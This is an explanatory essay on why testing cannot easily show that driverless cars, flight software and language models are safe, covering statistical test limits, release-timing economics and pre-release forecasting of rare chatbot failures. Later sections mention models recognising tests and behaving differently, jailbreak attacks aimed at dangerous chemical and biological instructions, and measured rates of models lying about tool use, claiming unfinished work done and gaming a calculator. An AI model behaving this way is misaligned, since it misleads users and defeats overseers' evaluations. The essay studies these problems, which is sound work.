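*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier, their makers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

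That is the minimum, and it assumes that the cars kill no one during the test. Measuring the death rate takes far longer, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures observed. With x failures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 failures. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars that really were 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive for a test to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer.

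| What the test should establish, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries | Miles for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals that of human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

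It takes fewer miles to show that injuries and crashes are rare than to show that deaths are. But the figures that assume a clean record are mostly theoretical, since Google's cars had already been in 11 crashes in their first 1.3 million autonomous miles. Smaller improvements are harder to detect, so it would take 215 billion miles to show that self-driving cars were 5% less deadly than human drivers.

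Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025. He asked why anyone would test with only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before mass operation, not what could be learned from the statistics afterwards. Jones's arithmetic is correct, but running 100,000 cars on public roads is already wide deployment. Robotaxi companies have driven far more miles since 2016, largely by putting their cars into service.

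By the same calculation, a chatbot would need to give about 3 million test answers without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence. A service that gives a billion answers a day produces that many in a little over four minutes. Expected failures equal the number of queries multiplied by the probability of failure (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026), so a one-in-a-million fault would appear about 1,000 times a day in that service. To show with the same confidence that the fault appeared less than once a day, a developer would need about 3 billion test answers without a failure, equal to three days of public use.

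An individual user's risk is much smaller. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would meet the fault about once in 137 years. Testing can therefore show that a chatbot is reasonably safe for each user without showing whether it will harm several people every day. Whether the individual risk or the daily total matters more depends on the fault. A thousand garbled recipes a day would be a nuisance, but a thousand answers recommending dangerous doses could kill people. The same paper counts failures under three definitions, from harmful answers alone to a broad one that also includes gibberish, because the expected number depends heavily on the definition.

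### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation has much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the target, they would need about 30 billion hours of testing without a failure.

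The target is so strict because airlines fly a lot of hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that at ten times the target rate, or one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also carries many critical systems.

Engineers fix each bug they find, so the program improves. A reliability growth model fits a curve to that improvement to estimate the failure rate after the latest fix, which might save much of the testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs in an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers removed the first bug, and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. For software that reads ten inputs a second, the aviation target allows about one failure in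 360 trillion inputs. If the trend continued, the programmers would reach that target by removing 23 bugs.

Each remaining bug appears less often than the one before, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing on average. For the other five programs, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates depend on the assumption that a line fitted to a handful of points holds over another 11 orders of magnitude. Forecasting rare language-model failures from smaller samples requires the same kind of assumption, but over a much shorter range.

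Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in the testing of a real command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times the expected wait. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and the fitted trend will not reveal it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a driverless car's failures may fall steadily over many updates even though the latest update has made the car more dangerous.

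Redundant programs can fail on the same inputs, so testing each one separately doesn't show how rarely they fail together. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, a system that follows the majority should fail only about three times in a trillion, provided the programs fail independently. In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. The same problem affects a language model with a separate safety filter. If each misses one dangerous request in 1,000, the pair misses one in a million only if requests that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the filter, but a carefully disguised request may well get past both.

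### How far faster testing helps language models

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested faster than they operate. Their aircraft computer needs so much testing partly because it handles ten inputs every second and a test takes as long as real operation. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same one-in-a-billion target would take about 16 months. With one input a month, it would take 16 days. They did not expect this to help with many real-time systems, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody still has to decide whether each answer is correct.

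Chatbots partly fit the exception. Road tests of a car depend on traffic, but a model can answer stored questions as fast as the hardware allows, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Generating 3 million answers is therefore feasible, and few people expect a chatbot to be as reliable as a flight computer. However, the exception depends on testing a system faster than people use it. Even if each user of a popular chatbot asks only a few questions a day, all its users together may well ask them faster than any developer can test.

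The exception applies less well to agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Three million eight-hour tasks would take about 2,700 years to run one after another. A developer running 10,000 copies at once could finish in about 100 days, if it could pay for the computing and build 3 million different tasks with realistic files, websites and colleagues.

Checking the results is a bigger obstacle. If an expert needed one minute per answer, 3 million answers would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A large developer could afford that once, but probably not for every release. For a fault that appears once in a billion answers, checking would take 25,000 years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and found that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible, and that more of the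 remaining doubt now concerned whether engineers could trust the test set-up and the method of judging the results.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

The rule of three assumes that testers notice every failure, draw their inputs from real use, face no adversary and test a system that does not change. Strigini accepts that systems normally do change. He still finds the calculation useful because a claim that lacks enough evidence even under these ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

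Developers increasingly use another language model to judge the answers, since people are too slow. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million answers, which people could check. Missed failures are more serious. If the judge catches only half of them, testers need twice as many clean results to support the same claim, because the tests measure only the failures it detects. If neither the judge nor the model being tested can recognise a fault, no number of tests will reveal it. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to measure the judge's error rates on a smaller set of answers that people have labelled, then tighten the pass mark to allow for those errors and the uncertainty in measuring them. This works well for common failures, but for a fault that occurs once in a million answers, the developer may have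 no real examples on which to measure how many the judge misses.

Test inputs also need to match real use. If a tenth of a chatbot's users write in languages that the test left out, the model could fail all of those users and still get a perfect score. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, so a failure rate applies only to a system in a particular environment. Testers also can't reach the required number of tests by repeating the same prompts. Running 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each gives 3 million answers, but not 3 million independent tests. The repeated runs show how often chance turns a normally good answer into a bad one, but not how the model would handle a different prompt.

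Unlike a car, a language model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Even questions copied exactly from real use would then be unrepresentative if something else about the set-up revealed the test. Kaur points out that more tests of this kind may add little, because they all measure how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

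A failure rate is less useful when someone is trying to make the model fail. A fault that affects one ordinary prompt in a million may affect every prompt from an attacker who has found the right wording and shared it online. The developer then needs to know how hard that wording is to find. Kaur therefore treats a measured rate as a property of the model, the attack and the scoring rule together. A good attack can be a very efficient test. In one of her hypothetical examples, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, that result is as strong evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 clean benchmark answers would be that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

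This approach works only if someone knows those percentages, which depend on the attacker's skill, as Gray Swan's two rounds of attacks on Fable 5.1 showed. An attack that breaks every model also doesn't help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

Finally, the system must stay the same after the test. Strictly speaking, a new version starts again with no clean tests. Developers now replace their models within months, and a company that builds a product on one can change the product's behaviour in an afternoon by rewriting the model's instructions. Some of the earlier evidence should still count after a small change, but keeping all of it would be reckless, and the rule of three provides no way to decide how much to keep.

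### What confidence before the test adds

The rule of three also leaves out everything engineers know about a system apart from its test results. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge by starting with a probability that the system is safe enough, based on its design and on analysis, and updating that probability as test results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini used this method to show how little a feasible test contributes when the reliability target is extreme. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). So 1,000 hours without failure give an even chance of another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of another million. To conclude after those 1,000 hours that the system had an even chance of lasting a million more, the observer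 would have needed to believe almost the same thing before the test. In one of their examples, that earlier belief was 46%.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question. They supposed that a company had designed its car to be 100 times safer than a human driver and was 90% confident, before any road test, that it had succeeded. They assigned the other 10% to the worst case for this calculation, a car only just more dangerous than a human driver. This is the worst case because miles without a death are weaker evidence against such a car than against a more dangerous one. The company would then need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to reach 95% confidence that its car was at least as safe as a human driver.

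The reason is easiest to see in odds. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe, and 95% means 19 to 1, so a company that starts at 90% only has to about double the odds to reach 95%. Driving 69 million miles without a death does this, because a car 100 times safer than a human driver will almost certainly manage it, while a car as dangerous as a human driver has about a 47% chance. A company with only 10% confidence starts at odds of 1 to 9 and has to multiply them by 171 to reach 95%. It would need 476 million miles without a death, more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

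This is a good reply to Kalra and Paddock, since nobody would put a car on the road knowing only its mileage. But the 69 million miles figure depends on justified confidence in a very ambitious design goal, and a company that merely felt 90% sure would get the same answer from the formula. The method also requires far more driving once people die. To show a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' calculation requires about 79 billion miles, even with the company's original 90% confidence, while Kalra and Paddock's requires 5 billion.

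The method also applies to updates. Suppose a company releases a second version of the car after the first has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the company is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs no further testing. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more clean miles. If it is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did, because its confidence in the design goal applied to the old version and it has only a fairly weak belief that the new one is as safe. The same figures apply when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city. Even a small doubt about an update therefore adds millions of miles of testing, so developers have reason to work on showing exactly what an update has changed.

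A good record with earlier products supports only moderate confidence in the next one. If a company's method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and nobody had an opinion about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful releases, that is 6 in 7. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Iterative deployment produces this kind of evidence, but a developer would need a very long run of similar releases before the record alone could justify much less testing.

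Design can provide stronger evidence, especially if a simple part of the system limits the damage that a complicated part can do. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the 1990s, is an example. According to Bishop and colleagues, its main protection software was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system. Regulators accepted this weaker claim after examining how the software had been produced and analysing its code, and extensive testing on representative demands later supported it.

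Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for cars, in which simple software that engineers can check by conventional methods brings the car to a safe stop when the machine-learning system fails. A general chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a safe stop, since the harm may lie in the answer itself. The arrangement is easier to apply to agents. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent prepare payments, but ordinary software blocks any payment above a fixed limit. To rule out one enormous payment, the bank needs good evidence that the limit works and that the agent cannot change it or get around it with many small payments, but it does not need millions of clean trials of the agent.

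## Economic models of when to release

Even after testing, a system usually has some chance of a serious fault, so a developer has to decide whether another month of testing is worth the delay. Suppose a finished system would provide 10 units of benefit a month and has a 20% chance of containing a fault that one more month of testing would certainly find. If the developer releases the system with the fault, the fault will do 30 units of harm before someone finds and fixes it. Waiting therefore prevents an average of 6 units of harm (20% of 30) but forgoes 10 units of benefit, so the developer should release. If the fault would also cause an irreversible loss of 500 units, waiting prevents an average of 106 units of harm (20% of 530), and the developer should wait. Waiting would still be worthwhile if the chance of a fault were only 2%.

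The example assumes that testing finds the fault and that use reveals it quickly. Economists who have modelled the release of AI disagree about timing in large part because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its harms.

### Learning while waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), models an economy that can switch, sector by sector, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, and everyone then knows about it. Some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, just as schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after discovering that they harm learning. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, because people can do more harm by misusing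 a more capable system.

In this model, society learns about the risk by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology. µ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive. As long as no disaster occurs, µ falls at the rate λµ(1 − µ). In the paper's numerical example, µ starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and a disaster, if one is coming, would take 20 years on average to arrive. µ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

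A sector should switch when its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. The sectors with the least potential damage switch first, and others follow at an increasing pace as µ falls. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, half of the sectors that switch cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

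In the paper's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted sooner in the first sectors but later in the more dangerous ones. By the paper's formula, the first sectors switch after about nine years, compared with 18 for a slower-improving technology, because the faster one overtakes the old technology sooner. The more dangerous sectors should wait longer because the potential damage also grows faster, and the long-run benefits are so large that a few years' delay hardly reduces them. This longer wait is justified only if the damage exceeds the technology's output. When damage is small, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

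These times are not a forecast for AI. The new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, so delaying it sacrifices nothing at first, but a hospital that delays a useful diagnostic system loses its benefits from the first day. For simplicity, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning does not depend on use, and they argue that people can recognise many potential misuses without wide adoption. They accept that early use in a few sectors might teach something, but leave that to future work.

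### Learning through use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that people notice harm only if someone uses the system. In his two-period model, a regulator chooses what share of potential users will have the system in the first period, then chooses again in the second after seeing whether anyone has noticed harm. If the system is harmful, the chance of noticing in the first period equals the share of people using it, so full release is certain to reveal the harm.

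Under these assumptions it can be worth releasing a system that will probably do more harm than good at first. Suppose, again as an illustration, that full use brings a benefit of 10 per period, that a harmful system causes damage of 30, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If the chance of harm is 40%, full release loses 2 on average in the first period. But there is a 60% chance that the system is safe and provides another 10 in the second period, worth 5.4 on average today, and if it is harmful the regulator withdraws it. Overall, release gains 3.4. It remains worthwhile up to a 49% chance of harm, compared with 33% if the regulator could learn nothing. (The draft prints the formula for this threshold with a sign error. The 49% follows from its payoffs.)

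If users cannot give up the system, the regulator has to be more careful. The table uses the same numbers to show what share of users should get the system in the first period. In the middle row, tests detect half of harmful systems during that period.

| How the regulator learns of harm | 30% chance of harm, release can be undone | 30% chance, release cannot be undone | 35% chance, release can be undone | 35% chance, release cannot be undone |
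|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| From tests | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only from use | 100% | 59% | 100% | 46% |

When release is permanent and tests are informative, the regulator should wait, as Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude. When release is permanent but the regulator can learn only from use, it should start by releasing the system to roughly half of users, at either level of risk. This is slower than releasing it to everyone at once but faster than blocking it.

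Gans argues that laboratory tests can identify a system's direct effects but not how people and institutions adapt to it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. The argument is convincing for those harms, and Gans (2025) kept it in the published version. It is less convincing for faults in individual answers, because small releases are almost useless in Gans's model, where giving a system to 1% of users has only a 1% chance of revealing that it is harmful. If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day, 1% of its traffic would trigger a one-in-a-million fault about ten times a day. Gans does not recommend rushing in practice. In an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), he called for more small-scale experiments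 while it is still possible to limit the damage.

### Mandatory limited trials

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models how many people should use an AI system in a trial before wide release. A developer can first give the system to a limited number of users, m. The probability that this trial produces useful information is (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed for certainty and α is less than 1, so each additional user raises the probability by less than the one before. If α is 0.5, a trial with 1% of κ users has a 10% chance of producing useful information, and a trial with 25% has a 50% chance. In the model, a regulator should enlarge the trial until the value of the extra information from one more user no longer exceeds the expected harm. Even a successful trial leaves some uncertainty, because short-run harm may differ from long-run harm.

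A developer that is worried enough will run a trial voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues say Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 resembles the trials in their model. But in the model, an unregulated developer runs too large a trial and later releases some systems it should withdraw, because other people suffer most of the harm. The developer may also underestimate the risk.

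Making developers pay for the harm they cause solves the problem only if they and the regulator agree about the risk. A developer that sees almost no danger expects to pay almost nothing and releases anyway. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm, and charge optimistic developers more to make them cautious. But it cannot observe what developers believe, so they would all have a reason to claim to be pessimistic. Limits on use work without the regulator knowing what the developer believes. The regulator caps the number of users in the trial, then approves wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Limits also work when a developer could not pay for a very large harm.

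This policy is optimal in the model, but the model measures welfare by the regulator's own beliefs. If the regulator is far too pessimistic, blocking a useful system still counts as a success. The paper also mentions that dominant firms might capture the regulator and that high compliance costs could stifle innovation, but the model includes neither problem. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient, and favoured combining mandatory testing with liability. Governments should therefore be wary of basing a law on either version.

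The policy also depends on being able to undo the trial. If the first release is permanent, the regulator in the economic model can only allow it or forbid it. The policy therefore suits AI models that stay on the developer's servers better than those people can download.

### Gradual limits and early access for defenders

Some harms may become visible only after many people have used a system for a long time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning from both use and the passage of time. They find that a regulator should cap how far a developer can scale up by each date and adjust later caps as evidence arrives. The cap restrains a developer that cares too little about the danger. A developer that has seen signs of danger unknown to the regulator may choose to grow more slowly than the cap allows, which also benefits society.

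In the model, this rule gives the best guarantee against the worst case, whatever the developer knows and however much it discounts harm to others. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would always have reason to keep following later. The result supports a staged release but does not determine how long each stage should last, which depends on the regulator's estimates of benefit, harm and the speed of learning. The model also assumes that a developer can never scale back.

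*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game between attackers and defenders to examine who should get a new model first. If everyone gets it at once, attackers are ready to exploit a software flaw before defenders can ship a fix. If only defenders get it, attackers are left with the previous generation, and defenders can start shipping fixes before the attacks are ready. Early access for defenders was the best policy at every cost the paper examined, for 12 or 24 rounds depending on the setting. Delaying public release can therefore help even if nobody learns anything new about the model, because defenders use the time to reduce the harm it could do.

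### The cost of waiting for better driverless cars

The best-known estimate of the harm from delaying release is about driverless cars. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares how many people would die on the roads if driverless cars were released once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or only once they were 75% or 90% safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, and they reach 80% of driving in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more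 lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the short term in most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early release could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

The argument relies on cars improving as they drive more miles. Waiting did about as well only when the cars improved quickly without wide use, which the report called implausible. But the head start probably explains more of the gap between the two scenarios than faster learning does. The cars released early become 90% safer in 2035, only five years before the others go on sale. By 2040, though, people have been buying the early cars for 20 years, and replacing the cars on the road takes decades. A chatbot can reach millions of people within weeks, so delaying it by a year loses roughly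 a year of benefits and has much less effect on how many people use it decades later.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates deaths from users' own assumptions about how fast cars will improve and how fast people will buy them. The model does not predict either rate, so agreement among 500 scenarios shows that the conclusion holds across the assumptions Kalra and Groves tried, not that those assumptions are right. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics company, and said that this had no influence on the work.

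Regulators would also struggle to apply the 10% rule. RAND's calculation of test miles implies that no developer could show a 10% reduction in deaths before release. Kalra acknowledged there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. She thought a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She also thought the right point for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

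Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs robotaxis, make a related argument about delay in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. They point out that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, about 108 a day. But delay accounts for few of those deaths. If automated cars that were 10% safer had done 1% of the driving, they would have prevented about 39. The case for early release therefore depends mostly on what happens later, when there are more automated cars and they are safer.

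Airbags are a safety product that engineers improved after release. Early designs endangered some occupants, and Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates of 320 deaths from airbag deployments up to 2009 and about 50,000 lives saved between 1975 and 2017. Releasing them was clearly worthwhile. But investigators could examine a crash and attribute a death to the airbag, and attributing harm is much harder when a chatbot's bad advice contributes to an illness months later.

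### How the assumptions change the answer

The economic models account for whether people can stop using a system, but a system that is easy to withdraw can still do permanent harm. A company can recall a faulty car, but the car may already have killed someone. If a chatbot helped someone make a pathogen, withdrawing the chatbot afterwards would not help. The release decision should therefore depend on how much damage can occur before anyone can stop it, which is why the loss of 500 changed the decision in the first example.

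That example also assumed that someone notices the harm. If a fault goes unnoticed for ten times as long and its cost grows in proportion, it costs 300 instead of 30. Waiting then saves 60 and forgoes only 10, even if no loss is irreversible. Learning through use is a strong argument for releasing a car, since crashes are hard to miss, but a weaker one for releasing software that unfairly rejects loan applications. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and may never suspect a fault.

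Waiting is useful only if tests can find the fault. With the irreversible loss included, the expected loss from the fault is 106. A month of testing that finds the fault half the time reduces that loss by 53, so it is still worthwhile. If the testing finds the fault only one time in 20, it reduces the loss by 5.3, which is less than the delay costs. Release is still unsafe in that case, so the developer needs a better test, a safer design or a much smaller first release rather than another month of the same testing.

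A company may also decide differently from society because it bears only part of the damage. If it keeps the whole benefit of 10 but expects to pay only 5% of the damage, waiting saves it 5.3, which is less than the benefit, so it releases a system that society would want held back. RAND's totals have a similar limitation because they give equal weight to a passenger saved and a pedestrian killed by a driverless car, although the pedestrian never chose to take the risk.

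Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies in different sectors may adopt a technology in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. The platforms would then adopt the technology early, although it would be better for society if they adopted it late. A single tax on all uses of AI would slow adoption in every sector without changing the order. Separate taxes for each sector could change it, but setting them requires detailed knowledge of the damage AI could do in each one. Where such taxes are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest forbidding the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of a disaster is low enough, while letting companies in other sectors choose when to adopt it.

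## Experiments that predict failures before release

The economic models take the chance of a fault as given, but a developer has to estimate it, and a feasible test for a rare fault often finds no failures. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to learn more from such tests. The Anthropic group extrapolated from the most dangerous prompts in a small sample to the most dangerous in a much larger one. The OpenAI group had an unreleased model write replies in conversations that users had already held with its predecessor. Both methods produce numerical forecasts, whose accuracy the researchers could check.

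### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that fails to get a harmful answer on the first attempt may succeed on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each failed prompt was to produce the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They estimated it by running the prompt many times or, much faster, by computing how likely the model was to write one particular harmful sentence. The rule of three does not take this probability into account. If 1,000 prompts are each tried once and none produces the behaviour, the rule gives the same upper limit on the failure rate whether the most effective prompt had one chance in 50 of working or one in a billion.

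They then worked out how much more dangerous the worst prompt becomes as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest probability is a rough estimate of Q(100) and the highest is a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but no prompt provides a direct estimate of Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

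−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + k ln n

This is a straight line when the left-hand side is plotted against ln n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods, predicts such a line for many distributions but not all. Jones and colleagues fitted c and k to the ten highest values in the test and extended the line.

According to the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the most dangerous prompt's probability of working by the same proportion. To illustrate with invented numbers and only two points, suppose the tenth most dangerous of 1,000 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of working (10⁻⁶) and the most dangerous has one chance in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts has about one chance in 460 of working, and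 the most dangerous of 100,000 has about one in 60. An attacker with 100,000 similar prompts could therefore expect to have one that works when tried a few dozen times, even though no prompt in the test was likely to work.

The forecast is sensitive to which prompts happen to be sampled. If the most dangerous prompt in the example had one chance in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be one in 340 instead of one in 60. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces these swings but does not eliminate them.

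Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers used small samples of these prompts to forecast how likely the most dangerous prompt in a larger sample was to elicit such instructions. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the combinations of sample sizes and models they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

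The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, even though most forecasts were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore typically have been wrong by a factor in the thousands. Measured as differences in probability, the errors averaged under two percentage points, because the chance of a model writing one exact sentence is usually tiny. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they would make a developer overconfident.

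A real attacker would accept any useful answer, not just one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts on Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times each and counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered one model and only substances for which no prompt in a sample of 100 had worked more than half the time.

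Prompts that rarely break the model can also be dangerous in large numbers. If 100,000 prompts each have one chance in 50,000 of breaking the model, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. A developer who looked only for prompts that reliably break the model would miss this combined risk. Jones and colleagues forecast it from 1,000 prompts and were off by a factor of 20 on average.

These results depend on the test prompts and the later prompts coming from the same source. In the experiment, one model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Real attackers change their wording when it fails and share what works, and ordinary users find new uses for a new model. A small trial with real users would give a developer more realistic prompts, but only from the people in the trial.

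The researchers also extrapolated by at most about a thousandfold, because they needed to check their forecasts. Going from 1,000 test prompts to the billion that a popular service may receive in a day is a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but in one application their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. They tested models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which are now several generations old. The method can be applied to current models, but it may not be as accurate on them.

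### Replaying past conversations

Model-written prompts show what might happen if people asked for dangerous instructions, but not how often people ask for them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) addresses this by using real conversations. The method resembles a shadow run, except that the conversations have already ended.

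Suppose a user asked ChatGPT to explain a tax form, read the answer, and then asked whether it had checked this year's rates. The researchers delete the old model's reply to that last question and everything after it, then have the unreleased model reply instead. They do this for a large random sample of conversations. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had been tracking, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, counts the known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, GPT-5 Thinking counts the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

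The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which eleven concerned content, such as harassment, extremism and help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business customers, users of the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to them.

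For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore still blind to the results, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide whether to release the model.

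### How accurate the replays were

The table compares some of the revised forecasts with what happened. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
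| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most impressive forecast is the one for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within about 5%. A developer who had seen that forecast before release could have looked for the cause.

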